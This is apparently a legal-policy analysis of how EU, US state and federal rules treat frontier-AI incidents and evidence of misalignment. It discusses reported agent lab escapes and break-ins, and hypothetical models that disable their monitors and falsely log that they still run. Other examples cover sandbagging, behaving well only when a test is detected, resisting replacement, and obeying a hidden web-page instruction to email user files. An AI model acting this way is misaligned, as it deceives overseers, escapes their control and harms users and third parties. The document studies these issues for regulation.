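Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during tests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Critics conclude that the Commission cannot use the Act against a company whose unreleased model escapes from a laboratory. A Commission official has replied that the Act applies once the effects reach the EU market.

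The Act's wording favors the critics, at least for an entirely new model. The exclusion depends on when the testing takes place, not where its effects are felt. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The official's view fits the Act's purpose better, since a hacked company in Europe suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was on sale. But the exclusion requires such tests to comply with other EU law, so the critics can answer that rules against hacking already cover the case.

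The critics' argument fails for a model that is already on sale, because the exclusion covers only what happens before release. A provider that tests a released model remains subject to Article 55, and an escape during the test is evidence about a product people are using. Anthropic's incidents seem to have involved both released and unreleased models. In July, Anadolu Agency named the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The Commission may therefore have a firm legal basis for some of its questions and a weaker one for others.

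If OpenAI or Anthropic was testing an unreleased version of a model it already sold, the Commission could rely on its broad view of a model's lifecycle to argue that the model was already on the market. Even if the Act does not cover the test itself, the Code's rule on similar models may require a signatory to consider what the test revealed about the models its customers use.

None of this would help the company in the example, whose model is already on sale.

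### Enforcement by the American states

Only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. It applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but do not face this penalty.

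A $1 million penalty is very small for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.005% of it, and properly repeating a set of biological tests with outside experts might cost more. The total penalty could rise if a court counted each missed test or misleading page as a separate violation, but the statute does not specify how to count violations. A lawsuit would also be embarrassing, and evidence revealed in court could support claims by customers or investors.

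Under SB 53, if a company promised to repeat its tests within 60 days and missed the deadline, California's attorney general could make it pay a penalty but would need some other legal basis to make it run the tests. The statute also gives the state no power to take a model off the market.

Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's attorney general should eventually have better evidence than the other two attorneys general about whether companies follow their frameworks, because of the yearly audits.

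There is little public record of enforcement. California's attorney general has announced no action over the allegation that OpenAI broke its framework. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were already investigating the agent incidents, but ECO's account does not identify the states or the laws they are using. Because SB 53's incident rules probably do not cover most of these break-ins, the states may be relying on older laws about computer crime or consumer protection.

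### The Federal Trade Commission and federal pre-emption

On 30 September 2026, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC does not enforce the state laws, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include a company advertising a model as safe after its own tests have shown otherwise.

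An FTC case could lead to an order requiring an AI developer to retest its models on a schedule, which SB 53 cannot do. The agency often settles such cases with an order that binds the company for many years, and its privacy orders have required regular outside assessments. There is no sign yet that the FTC is planning a retesting order, and it would first have to show that the company had misled or unfairly harmed consumers.

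The federal government is trying to weaken the state laws. The December 2025 executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the federal task force has to persuade a court, for example by arguing that a state is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce or that existing federal rules take priority. Developers still have to comply with the state laws unless the task force succeeds or Congress overrides them.

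If a court or Congress removed SB 53, the most important loss for released models would be the rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks. A promise to retest within 60 days would again be voluntary, except where the FTC or a contract could enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is aimed at *new* state obligations, so it might leave today's laws in place but prevent states from adding a duty to report evidence that contradicts a published risk assessment.

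### Claims by people who are harmed

People in the EU who are harmed by a faulty product will also have stronger rights under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe, and supplying those updates was within their control. The directive does not itself require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that fails to do so may have to pay compensation. If a patient were injured because hospital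 software exceeded its authority, she could sue the software firm and possibly the model's provider as the maker of a component. The provider could not defend itself by arguing that its model had seemed safe at release if it had later left a dangerous fault unrepaired. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but only individuals can claim, so the hospital could not recover its own losses under it. The January model probably remains under the older rules, unless its provider changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

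## Do the duties cover evidence that a model is misaligned?

The university study of the January model concerned a *capability*, something the model can do. Evidence can also concern a *propensity*, something a model tends to do. A model is *misaligned* if it tends to act against the intentions or values of the people responsible for it, for example by switching off a program that monitors it or hiding its mistakes from its developer.

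Rules about dangerous abilities and harmful events don't fit evidence of misalignment well. A misaligned model may score as its developer expected on every test of ability. Much of the evidence comes from artificial tests. For example, researchers might tell a model that a fictional company is about to replace it, then watch whether it sabotages the replacement. Such a test harms nobody, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether the model would do the same in ordinary use. The developer can reply that it already knew what the model could do, that the test was contrived and that no harm followed, and all of this may be true even if the model is unsafe.

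The EU's Code of Practice covers evidence that a model is misaligned, though less directly than evidence of a dangerous ability. The American state laws mention it only narrowly, in one kind of reportable incident and in a rule about how developers use their models internally.

### Misalignment in the Code

Appendix 1.3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter lists ten propensities that can be sources of systemic risk. The first two are misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. Others include power-seeking, colluding with other AI models, and harmful resistance to goal modification, which means obstructing people who try to change the model's goals. The list also includes lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have.

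A signatory must cover misalignment in its assessment, because loss of control is one of the four risks that it must always consider. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and they list misalignment, deception and resistance to goal modification among its possible causes.

The rules on testing are looser. Signatories must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a provider could use "and/or" to justify testing only capabilities. That would be hard to defend for loss of control, since the tests must suit the risk and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If a record of what the model did in a test materially informs the understanding of a risk, the provider must include it in its Model Report. This is useful for misalignment, where one transcript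 of a model disabling its monitor can be more informative than an average score over thousands of tasks.

The Code classifies a model's ability to detect that it is being tested as a capability. How the model behaves when it detects a test is a propensity. The glossary's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately doing badly on it, so a single study can provide evidence of both the capability and the propensity.

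### Why the risk tiers can miss it

Signatories use measurable tiers to help decide whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires them to define these tiers by capabilities, and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities. They can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that they must always consider. Loss of control is one of those four, so its tiers must be defined by capabilities but can leave out propensities, even though this is the risk for which a model's tendencies matter most.

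A provider might define its tiers for loss of control by how long a model can work unaided and whether it can get round monitoring. If a study then shows that the model tries to get round monitoring ten times as often as the provider believed, the model stays in the same tier, because it is no more capable than before. If the provider's Model Report lists reaching the next tier as the only condition that would end its justification, the study does not meet it.

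There is a good argument for putting capabilities first. A model that completes a task once has shown that it can, whereas its tendencies vary with the circumstances and it may conceal them. Tendencies also matter much less if a model cannot do serious harm. But once a model has dangerous capabilities, tiers based only on capabilities cannot distinguish a model that reliably follows instructions from one that does not.

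The tiers are only part of the decision, because the provider must take account of everything it learned in its risk analysis. The Code gives training a model to behave safely as an example of a safeguard, so a finding about a model's tendencies can show that a safeguard has failed even if the model's tier stays the same.

A provider could remove much of the doubt by listing a condition about the model's behaviour. For example, its report might state that the justification fails if the model disables monitoring in more than 1 in 100,000 tasks in ordinary use. The Code allows such a condition but does not specifically require one.

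### When bad behaviour undermines the justification

Whether a finding about tendencies obliges a signatory to reassess its model depends on why the signatory accepted the risk.

Suppose the provider's justification is that the model is not capable enough to escape human control even if it tried, because it loses track of any task that takes more than an hour. A study then finds that the model resists being shut down in a fictional scenario. This finding does not undermine the justification, which does not depend on the model cooperating. The provider should still take note of it, since a later version may be able to handle longer tasks.

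Some findings about behaviour do weaken an argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are low. If the model copied itself to another server during the study, it showed an ability that the provider may have thought it lacked. The other case is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk. Evidence that the model sandbags is a reason to doubt its low scores.

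An argument from good behaviour is much more vulnerable to evidence of misalignment. Suppose a provider accepted the risk because its model, though able to disable monitoring, never did so in 10,000 independent test tasks. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. Here the limit is 0.03%. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the provider can expect at most about 300 failures a day, which it may have judged acceptable because other safeguards would catch them.

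A study then finds that the model recognises about 80% of such tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only the remaining 2,000 tasks provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which allows for up to 1,500 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit.

In this example, nobody has seen the model misbehave, but the study has undermined most of the evidence that it wouldn't. That can be enough to require reassessment under Measure 7.6, which depends on whether the justification still holds, because the study casts doubt on the *external validity* of the provider's tests. A difference in behaviour that has little to do with the risk would not be enough. For example, the provider learns almost nothing about loss of control from finding that a model writes more politely when it detects a test.

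Some providers may instead rely on monitoring, arguing that they would catch the model if it misbehaved. Like the argument from low capability, this argument can hold even if the model behaves badly, so the most damaging evidence is that the model can evade the monitoring. Many justifications will combine all three arguments. As models become more capable, providers will find it harder to argue from low capability and will depend more on the other two arguments.

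A provider cannot escape the duty by replying that the tendency has been there since release, because the model need not have changed.

Evidence that one model is misaligned can also affect the assessment of others. Measure 7.1 requires a provider to describe how it uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate others. If a misaligned model graded a newer model's safety tests, those results are doubtful, and the provider may have to reassess both models.

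### The model specification as a standard

People can tell whether a model departs from its developer's intentions only if they know what those intentions are. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to include in their Model Report a *model specification* describing how they intend the model to operate. It covers the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise different principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt.

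In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that the model specification requirement exists to help the AI Office judge whether a provider's safeguards suit the risks. One of his reasons is that a specification gives providers a baseline for spotting problematic deviations. He cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users, contrary to the company's published intentions.

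The specification's priorities among instructions are especially useful. Suppose an AI agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to email its user's files to a stranger, and obeys it. If the specification states that instructions on web pages do not override the user's, the agent has clearly departed from it. If the specification does not cover such conflicts, the provider can claim that the agent did what it was told.

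The Code does not state how detailed a specification must be. Chan reads it as requiring every intended behaviour, and every detail of a principle, that could significantly affect systemic risk. He notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave contained no principles on the model's autonomy, an omission that could matter for loss of control. He suggests that the AI Office look elsewhere for evidence of unstated intentions. For example, a company that advertises a model's ability to work alone presumably has some view of how much it should do alone. The brief is not official guidance and has not been formally peer reviewed, but its reading fits the Code's instruction to interpret the measures by their purpose.

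A departure from the specification triggers a reassessment only if it weakens the case for accepting a systemic risk. For example, a model that uses a forbidden swear word has departed from its specification without becoming more dangerous. A model can also follow its specification and still be unsafe, if the provider intended it to act with too little supervision.

A provider could also change the specification to match the bad behaviour. If its Model Report contains the full text, the AI Office can compare versions. But the Code lets the provider supply the specification through a link, and a web page can change between reports. The AI Office would be wise to save a dated copy of the page.

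### Deception of the developer in California's law

California's SB 53 has one category of critical safety incident that requires no injury or damage. In the text AGORA reproduces, it applies when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Each of these conditions excludes some evidence of misalignment.

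SB 53 does not define deceptive techniques. A model that disables a monitoring program and records in a log that the program is still running is probably being deceptive, but one that openly ignores an order to stop is not, though it may be dangerous. The Code's glossary covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not a model can intend to deceive. SB 53's phrase "to subvert" suggests that the deception must have a purpose, and a developer could argue that a false log entry was merely a malfunction. It is more practical to read the phrase as referring to what the deception would tend to achieve.

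The deception must also be aimed at the developer. The category does not cover a model that misleads a hospital's monitoring program, even though the hospital may be in more danger than the developer. A developer that has released a model for download may have no controls or monitoring left for the model to subvert. A model that falsely tells its developer it has finished a programming task has deceived the developer but has not necessarily evaded any control.

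The exclusion for tests covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls. If a model tampers with its monitor during an ordinary test of programming skill, the exclusion should not apply, because the testers were looking for something else. Nor should it apply to deception during training, because training is not an evaluation. Sandbagging in a biology test could also count as such deception, if a court accepts that safety tests are a form of control or monitoring.

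The exclusion is understandable because developers look for deception by creating situations that tempt a model to deceive, and a duty to report every case they found would punish those that look hardest. However, developers are also most likely to catch deception in these tests before it causes trouble. If a developer found in such tests that a model already on sale regularly deceives its monitors, SB 53 would not require an incident report.

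The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because the deception must *demonstrate* an increase in catastrophic risk, not just suggest one. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase, though the developer's previous assessment is the natural choice. Deception of this kind is relevant because evading a developer's control is one of the three forms of catastrophic risk in the statute, but the risk must still be of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A developer could argue that hiding a deleted file does not demonstrate a risk on that scale. The state might reply that the same model does far more sensitive work elsewhere and that its tendency to deceive would carry over.

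Other parts of SB 53 add little about misalignment in released models. Developers' frameworks must describe how the developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but this requirement doesn't mention propensities. The frameworks must also cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but only when the developer uses the model internally.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's text of the bill defines the category in the same words as California's. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the bill became law as chapter 96. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, leaves out the exclusion for tests, so a reader could conclude that a developer must report deception in its own experiments. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the category with both of its limits. Illinois's definitions closely follow those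 of the other two states.

New York's 72-hour deadline, which can start from a reasonable belief, is demanding for this kind of incident. When a monitoring program stops, engineers may need weeks to rule out a software fault. But a developer that finds a stopped monitor and a false log entry in several unrelated tasks may already have a reasonable belief, if the increase in catastrophic risk is also clear enough.

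### What company frameworks add

Of the large developers' frameworks, Anthropic's policy deals with misalignment most explicitly. But it promises an extra analysis of misalignment risks within 30 days only for models in internal use. A finding about a released model that Anthropic does not use internally would wait for the next Risk Report.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, misalignment is a reason for precautions once a model is capable enough, but new evidence of misalignment is not clearly a reason to reassess an unchanged model. Under OpenAI's separate framework for EU models, such evidence is a reason to reassess, through the Code's general test. Google DeepMind may revise its safety case in response to such evidence, but does not promise to.

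### One finding in three versions

Suppose a company that has signed the Code sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' servers. The underlying model is above every threshold, and all the EU and state duties already apply, except those that begin in Illinois in 2028. In its Model Report, the company accepted the risk of losing control of the model because, in 10,000 test tasks, the model never interfered with the company's monitoring program.

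Outside researchers find that the model never interferes with its monitor in tasks that look like tests, but in 3% of realistic tasks it switches the monitor off and records that the monitor is still running. The company must reassess the model under the Code, because the study removes the company's reason for accepting the risk. It doesn't have to file an incident report in the EU, because nothing happened outside the experiment. It also doesn't have to report to the American states, because the researchers designed their tests to elicit this behaviour. But it could breach the state bans on misleading statements if it kept claiming that the model does not evade oversight and the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

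The company searches its own records and finds 40 tasks in which the model did the same thing on customers' servers during ordinary use, without causing harm. It can no longer argue that the behaviour appears only in experiments. Under the Code, it should promptly restrict the agent or add safeguards while it carries out the full reassessment. Some of the 40 cases may also be near misses, if the unmonitored agent could have caused a serious incident.

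Under California's statute, the model has now deceived its developer outside a test, so the duty to report depends on whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could reasonably deny that risk if the servers ran websites for small shops, but much less easily if they controlled a regional power grid. The result would also change if the monitor belonged to the customers, because the statute covers deception of the developer and the model would have deceived the customers instead.

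**Access to another company's systems.** In another task, the agent switches off the monitor, finds a password and uses it to copy files from a customer's supplier. Under the Code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline applies.

Like the copying of files from the Polish factory, the break-in alone would not be reportable in the three states. But it makes the deception look more serious, because a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one form of catastrophic risk, and the model has now used its freedom from monitoring to carry out an attack. The state would still have to show that the event demonstrates a risk as large as the statute requires.

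| Regime | Outside study | Ordinary use, no harm | Access to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory | Reassessment and updated Model Report | The same, with prompt safeguards | The same, plus an incident report within 5 days |
| EU, non-signatory | General duty to assess and mitigate the risk; no specified trigger or deadline | The same | The same, plus an incident report without undue delay if a harm listed in the Act followed |
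| California | No incident report | Report within 15 days, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same condition, but easier to meet |
| New York and Illinois | No incident report | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | The same condition, but easier to meet |
| Anthropic's policy | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, or possibly an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic also uses the model internally | The same |
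| OpenAI's framework for EU models | Updated report, because the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | The same | The same |

If the company had instead accepted the risk because the model was too weak to escape control, the first column would be less certain. A signatory would then have to reassess only if the study showed an ability the company had missed, or gave reason to think the model had hidden one.

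### Should the law name this evidence?

The main argument for an explicit duty is that waiting is unusually risky. A finding that a model deceives its testers casts doubt on earlier reassuring results and on any later ones obtained by the same methods, whereas a finding about biological weapons does not normally make the next biology test less reliable. Loss of control may also be hard to reverse. The Code's general wording already covers many of these findings, but a provider can still argue that the model's tier and tendencies are unchanged, and state law gives officials even less to rely on.

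A narrow duty could apply when a provider receives credible evidence that a released model evades oversight, or behaves materially better when it detects a test. The provider would have 30 days to tell the regulator whether its case for accepting the risk relied on the behaviour in question, and whether that case still holds. The provider would have to repeat its assessment only if it answered yes to the first question and no or "not sure" to the second.

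Critics of such a duty would point to false alarms. Models often produce strange text, and if a tester instructs a model to pursue its goal at any cost, its doing so is weak evidence of misalignment. Automatic detection has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a day and deceives its developer in ten of them. A detector that catches all ten, but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent tasks, will produce about 1,010 alerts a day, of which only about 1% will be real.

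This is a good reason not to start a legal deadline with every alert. The duty could instead begin when a person has reviewed the case and found no ordinary explanation, such as a software fault or an instruction to play a role. The review would also need a time limit, because otherwise the provider could leave inconvenient alerts unread.

These findings are also hard to replicate. A small change in a prompt's wording can make the behaviour disappear, and outside researchers may be unable to repeat their work after the provider updates the model. The provider can usually repeat it, because it can keep the old version and run the original prompts many times.

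Replication is also harder to interpret for misalignment than for a dangerous ability, since a model that recognises tests may recognise the replication too. If the provider's test looks more artificial than the original, a clean result shows very little. But treating every clean result as further proof of deception would be unfair, because the provider could then never clear its model. The provider can instead use evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as records of ordinary use, or agree with the researchers beforehand on a realistic test and on what result would count against their finding.

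Finally, an explicit duty might discourage research, and SB 53's exclusion for tests reflects a similar worry. The duty would discourage less research if it applied to evidence from any source, because a company could not avoid it by declining to study its own model while outsiders did. Legislators could also keep the first report confidential and provide, as the Code does for incident reports, that submitting it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

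Companies might also respond by training their models to pass the published tests. According to the Code, training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. A regulator should therefore ask how a provider fixed the problem as well as whether the test result improved. If the provider trained the model on the researchers' scenarios, it needs to show that the model also behaves better in realistic situations it was not trained on.
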